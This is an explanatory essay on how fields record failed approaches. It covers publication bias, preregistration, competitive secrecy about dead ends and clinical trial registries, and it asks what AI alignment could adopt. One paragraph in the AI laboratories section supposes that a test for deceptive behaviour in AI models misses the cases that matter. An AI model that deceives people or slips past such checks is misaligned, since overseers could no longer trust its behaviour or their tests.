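# Recording failed approaches: how research fields do it, why they often do not, and what AI alignment could adopt

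## What counts as a dead end, and what a record of one is for

In research, a dead end is an approach that does not reach its goal. An experiment, an argument or a mathematical proof can show this. Every field produces many dead ends because nobody knows beforehand which ideas will work, but researchers write up only some of them. These write-ups can be journal articles, entries in public registers, reports to safety offices, paragraphs in appendices or blog posts. Medicine and aviation have built institutions around such records, while other fields rely mostly on memory and conversation.

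AI alignment is a young field with this problem. Its researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check step by step. They work at the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at non-profit groups such as Redwood Research, at universities, and at a few government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment. Much of what the field finds appears outside journals and conferences, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and on the laboratories' blogs, so someone who searches only published papers will miss a good part of what has been tried.

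### Kinds of negative result

A negative result is a finding that a method, hypothesis or proposal did not do what people hoped. The term covers findings with little in common, so a record that suits one kind may be useless for another.

A study has a null result when it finds no effect that can be distinguished from chance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of the day. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't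 show that the models do not help, because so few people finished that the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The standard failure in machine learning is a new method that does no better than its baseline, the simpler or existing method it is compared with. Several groups had trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's gene activity. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with simple rules. One rule predicts the effect of activating two genes together by adding the changes each causes alone, and every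 model had a larger error than this rule. For changes to single genes that were not in the training data, none of the models tested consistently beat a rule that always predicts the average of the training data.

That paper reported tests of methods other people had already published, and such papers have a fair chance of getting into print. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, distinguish these papers from cases where a researcher's own new method performs worse than the baseline. The researcher often drops that work, expecting reviewers to reject it, and no one else learns of it.

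A single counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim in mathematics, so there is no question of sample size. Pierre de Fermat proposed in the 17th century that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five are, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler disproved the claim by finding that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 times 6,700,417.

A barrier result is a proof that no method in a certain class can solve a given problem. For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only compasses and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such construction exists. His proof does not cover other tools, and Greek geometers could already trisect an angle using a ruler with two marks on it. Readers can forget that a barrier result applies only to certain methods, and some people blame this mistake for the neglect of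 neural networks after the 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

Accidents and near misses differ from the other cases because nobody was running a test. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for the runway and flew low over aircraft waiting there before climbing away. Nobody was hurt. The runway lighting, the crew's procedures and air traffic control were all in daily use and had seemed good enough until that night.

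### What a record is for

The simplest reason to record a failure is to spare others from repeating it. Karl and colleagues note that by 2023 researchers were putting out more than 4,000 papers a month on artificial intelligence. With so many people at work, separate teams arrive at the same idea, as happened with GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image-recognition networks. The field loses little when both teams succeed, but when an idea fails and nobody reports it, each new team that tries it spends the same time and computing to find out. This argument relies on the size of the field rather than a count of duplicated failures, so it does not establish how large the waste is.

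Reading about the failure also helps someone who still wants to try the idea, because it can show them what to fix. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explained that the networks then used for sequences failed to retain information from far back because the training signal faded as it passed through many steps. Three years later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a design meant to fix that fault.

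When failures go unpublished, the published successes also become misleading. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, defines publication bias in its handbook as the publication or non-publication of findings depending on their nature and direction. In practice, successes are published more often than failures. Suppose twenty teams test the same worthless treatment, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive. On average, one team will see an effect. If only that team publishes, readers will find one successful study and no trace of the nineteen null results, which are uninteresting individually but together would overturn the claim.

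A record of a failed approach can serve as a warning to people already using it. John Hampton, a British cardiologist, described a well-known case from his own research in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an article for the James Lind Library. Around 1980 it seemed obvious to doctors that drugs which suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. Hampton's team gave one of them, lorcainide, to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. The drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but nine of the patients who took it died, against one on placebo. The team attributed the difference to chance. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper at once, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the researchers moved on to other treatments. They published the trial only in 1993, after adding "publication bias" to the paper's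 title. By then large trials had shown that drugs of this type could kill. In one of them, 56 of 730 patients on two related drugs died, against 22 of 725 on placebo.

The lorcainide trial succeeded on the question it was designed to answer. The evidence of a hazard was a side finding, so an archive that accepted only negative results would have had no reason to include the trial.

It is less certain than the usual account suggests that earlier publication would have made much difference. Hampton thinks the trial would have strengthened two reviews of the evidence from the late 1980s. The first found the odds of early death about a third higher on such drugs, though chance could explain the difference; the second found a statistically significant increase. But *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015), a letter from a long-standing campaigner for trial reporting, notes that reviews from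 that period showed the danger even without the lorcainide data, and that doctors kept prescribing the drugs anyway. Inattention to the published trials did more harm than the absence of this one.

### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A real success is fairly easy to interpret, because every part the method depended on must have been good enough, at least in that setting. A recorded failure is harder to interpret, because it shows only that something was wrong. The idea may be bad, or it may be sound but poorly executed, with a bug in the code or untuned settings. The fault may also lie in an auxiliary assumption, something the test took for granted, such as the accuracy of an instrument.

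Philosophers name this problem after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. The physicist needs other theories to derive a prediction from it, including those that explain how the apparatus works. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these theories is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one.

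Duhem meant this for physics, and later philosophers mostly extended it to every science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, and astronomers tried the same repair, proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that the fault lay in the theory for Mercury and in the assumed number of planets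 for Uranus.

There is now a similar dispute about the models of gene activity. In *Diversity by Design* (2025), Mejia, Miller and colleagues, most of whom work for a company in the field, blame the scoring. One common score compares the predicted change from untreated cells with the measured change. If untreated cells differ from all treated cells in some shared way, a rule that always predicts the average treated cell captures that difference and scores well, even though it uses no information about the particular gene. Another score averages the error over thousands of genes, most of which barely change, so a model loses little by missing the few that matter. Under scores that give those few genes more weight, the rule that always predicts the average earned no credit.

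A preprint of October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, covered 14 datasets and reported the opposite of the earlier finding, as its title states. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) found that simple rules nearly solve about 40% of the cases. Deep-learning models do better on the roughly 30% where such rules fail, but even there they don't predict the size of the changes correctly. Yet in *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear rule again beats every deep-learning variant tested, on scores meant to isolate the effect of each gene. A review article, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still unsettled.

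The original negative result remains useful during this dispute because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported what they held fixed. They listed the software versions, kept default settings where they could, limited the tuning of each model to three days and released their scripts. They also asked the models' authors to check the code. One group sent a correction, but it made that group's model perform worse, so the original version stayed. These steps make clumsy execution a less likely explanation for the result, though they don't prove that the execution was perfect. The argument can then focus on the scores, which the two sides can test. If the paper had reported only that "deep learning failed on this task", readers could not have narrowed down the possible causes.

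A record of a failed approach should include dates. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their null result cannot show what beginners could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

Some researchers think fewer failures should be published, since any of them might come from bad tuning or faulty code. Karl and colleagues reply that a small improvement can just as easily come from lucky settings or hand-picked data, and that careful experiments are the remedy in both cases. For example, in the paper that introduced one of the gene models, the linear baseline appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen, which made it easy to beat. However, one working example is enough to show that a method can work, while only a proof can show that it cannot, because that claim covers all the versions nobody tried.

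### Preregistration

Researchers can settle part of this before they start by preregistering, which means recording a study's question and method, in public or in a fixed file, before anyone knows the results. FORRT, a project that teaches open research practices, adds that the document is time-stamped and typically held by an independent party, so that outsiders can see what changed later. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* says that researchers must also report every analysis in the plan. That duty is the most important one for dead ends, because anyone can notice when a public plan has no result beside it.

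Hong and colleagues had named completion of the core tasks as their main outcome in advance, so they could not quietly replace it with a more favourable one. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled this as an analysis made after the fact, so readers can give it less weight. Naming the main outcome in advance has not caught on in machine learning, which Karl and colleagues attribute partly to the speed of the field.

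A plan can also lead researchers to disregard results it did not specify. Hampton's team had set out to count irregular heartbeats. Under the rules they followed, a difference in an outcome not specified beforehand was only a hypothesis for further study, so they felt entitled to set the nine deaths aside. They did not run that further study, and while the paper was unpublished, nobody outside the team knew there was anything to follow up.

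## Why people who find a dead end keep quiet about it

In the one part of social science where researchers have been able to follow every study from start to finish, most null results were never written up. Editors can also be an obstacle. Several journals rejected the lorcainide trial when Hampton's team tried to publish it.

### What became of 221 experiments

Unpublished studies are hard to count because usually nobody has a list of them. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used an archive that does list them, kept by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS, which is funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers submit proposals for peer review, and TESS archives the studies it runs. Franco and her co-authors searched for papers resulting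 from the 2002 to 2012 studies, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They could analyse 221 studies.

They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the authors' hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. They relied on the authors' descriptions of their results because authors decide whether to write a paper based on how they see the result.

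| Result | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

Researchers wrote up 96% of the strong results and 35% of the null ones. Journals published 62% of all the strong results and 21% of all the null ones. But once a paper was written, its result made little difference to whether it was published. Journals published 10 of the 17 papers with null results (59%) and 56 of the 87 with strong results (64%). Malhotra told Scientific American that social scientists often underestimate the size of the bias or blame it on editors and reviewers.

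This does not quite show that the editors are blameless, because seventeen papers is a small number and the authors chose which null results to write up. They probably chose the ones most likely to be published, so the other 31 might have been accepted less often.

A later group of TESS applicants behaved similarly. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who applied between 2012 and 2018. They found that authors were more likely to abandon statistically insignificant results before writing them up, but that significance had no effect on publication once a paper was submitted. The journal article from this project, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), reports that the tendency to abandon insignificant results was substantially weaker than in the previous decade. The change coincided with a movement for more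 open research practices, though the comparison can't show that the movement caused it.

Null results from TESS are probably more likely to be reported than most. TESS requires samples large enough to detect an effect, which makes its null results more informative, and researchers who had to compete for their data have more reason to use them. Franco and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias is milder in the rest of social science.

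In detailed emails, 26 researchers explained why they had left a null result unwritten. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish it, even though some found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit, which made the published record misleading as well as incomplete.

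Published papers can leave out failures too. When Franco and colleagues compared a set of articles with the original questionnaires, the questionnaires measured 8.7 outcomes on average and the articles reported 5.5. Some of the unreported outcomes may have been irrelevant, but a reader can't tell which.

### The reasons researchers give

The journal publisher Springer Nature surveyed researchers about null results from November 2024 to January 2025. Emery, O’Donnell and Dhand (2025), who work for the company, received usable answers from 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. Nearly all (98%) saw some value in null results, and 85% thought it important to share them. Among those who had produced null results, 68% had shared them or tried to in some form, such as a conference talk or a conversation with colleagues, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

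One chapter of the report, *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, covers 1,489 people who had null results and thought sharing important, but had not tried it. Respondents could choose several concerns:

| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% |
| I don't know which journal to send them to | 52% |
| I didn't know journals would publish them | 37% |
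| Other researchers are less likely to cite them | 35% |
| There is no incentive to share them | 32% |
| My co-authors or research group would not want to | 25% |
| My peers may think less of me | 21% |
| It takes too much time | 20% |
| It could harm my career | 13% |
| My institution or funder does not permit it | 9% |

Hardly anyone thought the results were useless: 4% doubted that sharing them would help other researchers much.

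The most common fear is that journals will reject the paper. Of 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper consisting mostly or entirely of null results, 58% said that a journal had accepted their latest one. That figure counts the final outcome, sometimes after several rejections, and the survey has no matching figure for positive results, so the fear may be less exaggerated than the figure suggests. A physicist at a US government institute described three rejections before a fourth journal accepted the paper. The physicist's colleagues never noticed it there, and still describe the disproved idea as "plausible but untested". A medical researcher in Denmark spent two years sending a paper to one journal after another, and had to make it sound less negative before one accepted it.

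Publishing a negative result can harm a researcher's career. A US physics professor showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, and lost a grant as a result. The paper is now well cited, but the professor describes the effect on their career as "entirely negative". However, of the 1,228 respondents who had published null results, 72% reported some benefit, such as an idea for a new hypothesis, and only 20% reported some harm.

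Springer Nature has a commercial interest in null results, since it makes money by publishing articles and, in the report, names its own journals as places to send them. It also recruited respondents through its own websites, mailing lists and social media accounts, and people who care about null results were more likely to take part. The 98% figure is therefore probably too high for researchers in general. The reasons respondents gave are more believable, since they broadly match those in the emails to Franco and her co-authors, who had no commercial interest. Neither source provides much evidence about industry, as only 4% of the survey's respondents worked for companies.

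### Private cost and public benefit

Most of these reasons arise because one person does the work of recording a failure while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a researcher takes one month to write up a failed method, and the paper saves ten other teams three months each. The field gains a net 29 months of work. The researcher loses a month that could have gone into a more promising project, and gets little in return if nobody cites the paper. The researcher can believe that null results matter and still not write this one up. Economists call a benefit to people other than the decision-maker a positive externality, and people tend to produce too little of anything that has one.

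Nobody in this example wants the other teams to fail. But if the ten teams are competitors, the researcher has a second reason to keep quiet, because he or she gains an advantage when each of them wastes three months. The Springer Nature survey probably missed this motive because its list of concerns had no option about helping competitors.

### A model of two competing firms

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models this second motive mathematically. In the model, two firms can each work on a risky or a safe line of research, but not both at once. The risky line may lead to a large prize, such as a new drug, or be a dead end. The safe line leads to a smaller prize that certainly exists. Both firms start on the risky line, which is worth more on average, and neither can return to a line it has left. Only the first firm to succeed on a line gets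 its prize.

Discoveries come at random times, and one firm makes them faster than the other. Successes are public because a firm has to patent or publish them to earn anything. Neither firm can see the other's dead ends or what the other is working on, so a firm that finds the risky line is a dead end can move to the safe line without the other noticing.

Consider the slower firm at the moment it finds the dead end. The risky prize does not exist, so only the safe prize matters now. If the firm announces what it has found, its rival will switch to the safe line at once and they will race for that prize. Write λ₁ for the slower firm's rate of discovery, λ₂ for the faster firm's, r for the discount rate, π for the safe prize and c for the expected cost of winning it. The race is then worth this much to the slower firm:

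W = λ₁(π − c) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + r)

The rival's speed is in the denominator because the rival may get there first. If the slower firm says nothing, it has the safe line to itself until the rival also discovers the dead end. Silence is worth:

W × [1 + λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + r)]

The term in square brackets is always greater than one, so silence is worth more than disclosure whenever W is positive, however small. With the figures Akcigit and Liu use for the drug industry, silence is worth about $11 million to the slower firm and disclosure about $6.6 million. The same reasoning applies to the faster firm, so either firm loses by telling its rival unless the safe line is worth nothing.

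When one firm keeps quiet about a dead end, another can keep working on an approach that the first already knows is hopeless. Akcigit and Liu call this kind of waste the dead-end inefficiency.

The second, the early-switching inefficiency, is that silence about real dead ends can also make people prematurely abandon an approach that would later have worked. A firm that has heard nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still searching or has found a dead end and left. The longer it hears nothing, the more likely it is that the rival has left. In the drug example, each firm starts out believing the risky line has a one-in-six chance of being good. After 36 months without news of any kind, the slower firm puts the chance at about 6% and moves to the safe line. Sometimes the line it abandoned would have produced a drug. If firms shared their dead ends, silence would no longer suggest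 that the rival had found one, and neither firm would leave early.

### What silence costs in the drug example

Akcigit and Liu compared competing firms with firms that share everything they find:

| | Competing in secret | Sharing findings |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work on risky lines per successful drug, both firms together | 14.9 | 11 |
| Research cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

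After one firm finds a dead end, the other wastes an average of 9.6 more months on it if it is the slower firm, and 11.4 months if it is the faster one.

These figures illustrate the model and are not measurements of the drug industry. Akcigit and Liu chose their inputs so that the secretive version would roughly match the industry's average development time and cost. The $499 million is therefore close to an input, while the 23% saving is the model's result. That result assumes that there are exactly two firms and that a dead end, once found, is final. The numbers are from the 2013 working paper. The journal article by Akcigit and Liu (2016) makes the same argument and describes both kinds of waste.

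In their most surprising result, the firms together lose $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned by sharing, even when the safe line has a net value of just one dollar. The firm that conceals the dead end gains less than a dollar, while its rival spends millions on hopeless research. Nearly all of the loss comes from this duplication, and early switching adds only about $24,000. However, the calculation counts only the firms' returns, not the effect on patients, who wait longer for the drug.

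The one-dollar result also shows how weak the motive for silence can be. In the model, a firm has no reason to speak, so one dollar is enough to keep it quiet. Real firms have other motives, and a slight preference for being helpful would outweigh a dollar. The result is best read as showing that the harm from secrecy can be far larger than the gain to whoever keeps the secret.

### Paying for failures

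If a firm gains little by keeping quiet about a dead end, a small payment should be enough to get it to report. Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme in which two firms deposit money with a mediator. The first to prove that the risky line of research is a dead end receives a payment from the other's deposit, and both move to the safe line. The payment must be large enough that a firm reports its discovery at once instead of leaving the scheme to exploit it alone. Both firms must also expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.

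When the safe line is worth one dollar, paying the slower firm 50 cents or the faster one 20 cents is enough to recover the whole $19.3 million. When it is worth $10 million, the payment rises to $4.7 million for the slower firm or $1.8 million for the faster one, and recovers $22 million. The slower firm needs a larger payment because disclosure brings a stronger competitor into its race.

The firms need a mediator because information is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what a failed experiment is worth without seeing the result, and once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

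Akcigit and Liu do not claim that their scheme is practical, since the right payments depend on details that no real mediator would know. The scheme also requires proof that a line of research is a dead end. Mathematicians can sometimes prove this, and their field already rewards impossibility proofs with publication. A laboratory usually has only a failed experiment, which may have failed because it was poorly executed, as Duhem's problem implies. If the scheme paid for reports of such failures, firms would be tempted to declare a line dead too soon, or to mislead a rival about a line that works.

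### When the prize is credit

Academics compete for credit, and the first to solve a famous problem gets most of it. Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, publishing an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. He was mostly protecting a promising idea. His later behavior fits the model more closely. After referees found a mistake in his proof, other mathematicians asked him to release the flawed version, and he refused because someone else might have repaired it and taken the prize.

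In the Polymath Project, by contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve a hard problem in the comments on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people wrote more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem. Everyone could see failed ideas as soon as someone posted them, so nobody had to repeat them. The project shows that researchers will share dead ends when they have agreed to share everything, although one success among volunteers does not establish that the method would work where careers depend on the result.

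Most academic work is less like a race than either example. The model applies only when a rival is working on the same line of research and would follow the researcher to the next one. A political scientist whose survey experiment fails will often have no such rival, and may move on to a different subject, so hiding the failure brings no advantage. Franco and her co-authors reported that researchers expected rejection or had lost interest, and none of the reasons they reported involved misleading a competitor. For ordinary academic research, then, the effort of writing up a failure explains silence better than strategy does. The model fits best where several groups are chasing the same well-known result.

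### Competing AI laboratories

The model's assumptions more closely fit companies that build large AI systems. If a company finds that a promising training method does not work, it can move its researchers and computing power to the next idea while a rival is still paying to test the first. Because they sell to many of the same customers, the company benefits from the rival's delay, and in the model any benefit is enough reason to keep quiet.

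The model's assumption that successes are public fits AI companies poorly. A drug company has to reveal its compound to patent it, but an AI company can sell access to its system without explaining how it trained it. If a company hears nothing about a method, the method may have failed, or a rival may be profiting from it in secret. Hearing nothing is therefore a weaker reason to give up, so companies should switch early less often, but they may duplicate successes as well as failures. The first company to succeed also doesn't take the whole prize, because several can profit from the same idea. This means a competitor's arrival does less harm, and companies have less reason to keep failures quiet. The model also leaves out that researchers take some knowledge of failures with them when they change employers.

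For alignment research, the most doubtful assumption is that a company gains when its rivals make mistakes. Suppose one company discovers that a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models misses the cases that matter. A rival that still trusts the test may release a dangerous model. An accident could then hurt the first company as well, directly or through public anger and new regulation. The first company therefore has a selfish reason to warn its rival, which grows stronger the larger the share of the harm it expects to bear.

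However, some alignment methods also improve a product, for instance by making an AI system follow instructions more reliably, and companies have the usual commercial reason to hide what they learn about those methods. Disclosing a failed safety method may also reveal a weakness in a system that the company already sells. The theoretical model omits this risk, since the only harm from disclosure it includes is a better-informed rival. The case for openness is therefore strongest for a failed method that no company sells or relies on, and weakest for one that protects a current product.

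Even a company that is happy to share such a failure has to spend researchers' time writing it up. Franco and colleagues propose prestigious outlets for null results, and suggest that funders could penalise researchers who don't write up funded studies. Either could help where the obstacle is time or fear of rejection. But a company that profits from its rivals' ignorance would have little reason to publish in a new journal. It would need a payment large enough to make up for the lost advantage, or a legal duty to report.

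## Clinical trial registries: a legal duty to report

Since 2007, US law has required the organisers of many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry, whether or not the treatment worked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, enforces the law.

### What doctors could read about antidepressants

To win approval for a new drug, a company has to give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency sees the plan of each trial before it begins. Its files therefore hold trials that no journal ever printed. In 2008 Erick Turner, of Oregon Health & Science University, and colleagues used these files to check what doctors could have read about 12 antidepressants, including Prozac and Zoloft. They found 74 trials with more than 12,000 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such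 cases, gives the counts:

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked favourable, but the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) favourable. As with the survey experiments in the TESS archive, outsiders could measure the gap only because someone other than the authors had kept a full list.

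The gap made the drugs look stronger than they were. The published trials overstated the effect size by 32%. Effect size here means the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by how widely patients' scores vary. The distortion also differed from drug to drug, which could mislead a doctor choosing between them. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, replacing the journals' data with the FDA's lowers the estimated effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone.

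### What goes into the registry, and when

A registry makes public the kind of list the FDA keeps. The National Library of Medicine runs the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Organisers fill in each trial's record in two stages.

The people running a trial first register a plan that describes its purpose and design, who may take part, where it will happen, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measurement they have agreed to use to judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within five years. US law lets them register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, so it does not strictly require preregistration. The delay probably does not matter much, because most trials have little data after three weeks.

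Later they add the results. Xtalks' *FDA urges over 2200 sponsors and investigators to submit missing trial results* says these usually include the number of participants, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes, and any adverse events, meaning medical problems that arose during the trial. Such an entry would have shown the deaths in Hampton's lorcainide trial.

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which COGR, an association of research universities, defines as the date when researchers examined or treated the final participant for the primary outcome. Organisers can get more time if they have a good reason or are seeking approval for the product. For example, LexBlog's *Compliance deadlines for new ClinicalTrials.gov requirements explained* (2016) says that a company testing a new use for a drug it already sells can wait until 30 days after the FDA approves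 that use, if it applies for approval within a year.

One "responsible party" is accountable for a trial's whole record. This is normally the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial), but the sponsor can pass the duty to the lead researcher.

The law does not cover phase 1 trials (small early studies that mainly test whether a drug is safe), small feasibility studies of medical devices, studies that only observe patients, or trials of behavioural treatments. In a letter to campaigners, the FDA (2024) said that most studies in the registry appear not to be subject to the duty to post results.

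The same letter mentions an exemption that matters more for failed approaches. If a trial ended before 18 January 2017 and the FDA has never approved the product, nobody has to post the results. Drugs that fail in trials usually never win approval, so for the law's first decade their sponsors could legally withhold the results.

For newer trials, the registry removes some of the secrecy that Akcigit and Liu's model of competing firms describes. A rival can see that a company has started testing a drug on patients, and should eventually see how the test went. But many drugs fail in the laboratory, in animals or in phase 1, and companies can still keep those failures secret.

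### From an editors' rule to a law

Registration spread slowly until medical journals demanded it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the organisers had registered it in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months that year.

A company that wants to be able to publish a success must register the trial before it knows the result, so the editors' rule gives it a reason to register every trial, including those that will fail. But editors cannot make a sponsor submit a paper, so the results of a registered trial can still go unpublished.

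The 2007 law addressed this second problem. According to *What is FDAAA*, an official summary, it widened the range of trials that sponsors had to register and required them to submit certain results. But sponsors could not always tell which trials it covered, Zarin (2016) explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, because it did not fully define many of its terms. A detailed rule, with a checklist for deciding whether a trial counts, took effect in January 2017, and sponsors had to comply from 18 April 2017 (*FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*). Results are due a year after a trial ends, so the first deadlines under the new rule fell in 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law.

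### Whether the published record improved

Turner's group repeated the antidepressant study with newer drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all of these as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, journals published seven (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were not published, and the other two appeared in a paper that made them look positive.

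For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05. This was half the gap for the older drugs, whose effect sizes were 0.41 and 0.31. The gap for the newer drugs disappears if one counts only the doses that the FDA clearly approved. Both groups of drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data.

The paper's list of trials gives no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, while all 22 trials that have a number reached a journal in some form. This fits the idea that registration makes a failed trial harder to hide. However, the unregistered trials were probably older, from a time when companies had fewer reasons of any kind to publish failures. Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major part in the improvement, but they also point to lawsuits and critical publications specifically about antidepressants.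 Four drugs are too few to separate these causes.

Heart research provides a more dramatic comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at trials paid for by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder. They included every trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that ran between 1970 and 2012, cost more than $500,000 a year and had published its main results. This gave them 55 trials:

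| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

None of the earlier trials had registered before publishing, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin argue that before registration, researchers could measure many outcomes and present the best result as the main one. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials could have claimed a success, which is not far from the 57% of earlier trials that did.

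Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift to comparisons with effective drugs, which make a benefit harder to show, is unlikely to explain the drop. Companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have produced more positive results. Hidden null results cannot explain the drop, because journals publish nearly all trials of this size and hiding failures would have raised the success rate. The later trials were also not testing unpromising new compounds, since the FDA had already approved all the treatments.

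Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, so a new treatment has less room to make a difference. The institute also became more involved in designing and running its trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

The dates are another reason for caution. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so most of those cannot have registered before they began. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before its publication. Researchers on these trials may have fixed the primary outcome in an internal plan years earlier, in which case the plan explains some of the effect attributed to the registry. The earlier success rate was also unusually high for large trials. *Agreement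 Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials across medicine, of which only 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

### Outcome switching

Researchers switch outcomes when they announce one primary outcome and then report another as the main result, usually because it came out better. A registry lets readers catch this, but only if someone compares the entry with the paper.

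*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's original 74. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of those. The authors presented ten of the 25 as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping primary and secondary ones. In five more, they reported the negative result but still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Readers needed the FDA's reviews to see that the first ten trials had failed on their original terms.

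Researchers can get a similar effect by changing the statistics. Patients drop out of every long trial, so the organisers have to decide in advance how to treat the missing scores. In two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the plan was to carry forward each patient's last recorded score. Neither trial showed that the drug beat placebo when analysed this way. The researchers published the trials only as a combined analysis, using a different method for the dropouts that produced a statistically significant benefit. They reported this benefit in the abstract, but did not report the separate null results until the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues combined the two trials again using the planned method and found an effect size of only 0.10, which chance could explain.

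Both desvenlafaxine trials were in the registry, but an entry that named only the outcome would not have exposed the change in the analysis. To expose this kind of switching, a record has to include the analysis plan as well as the research question.

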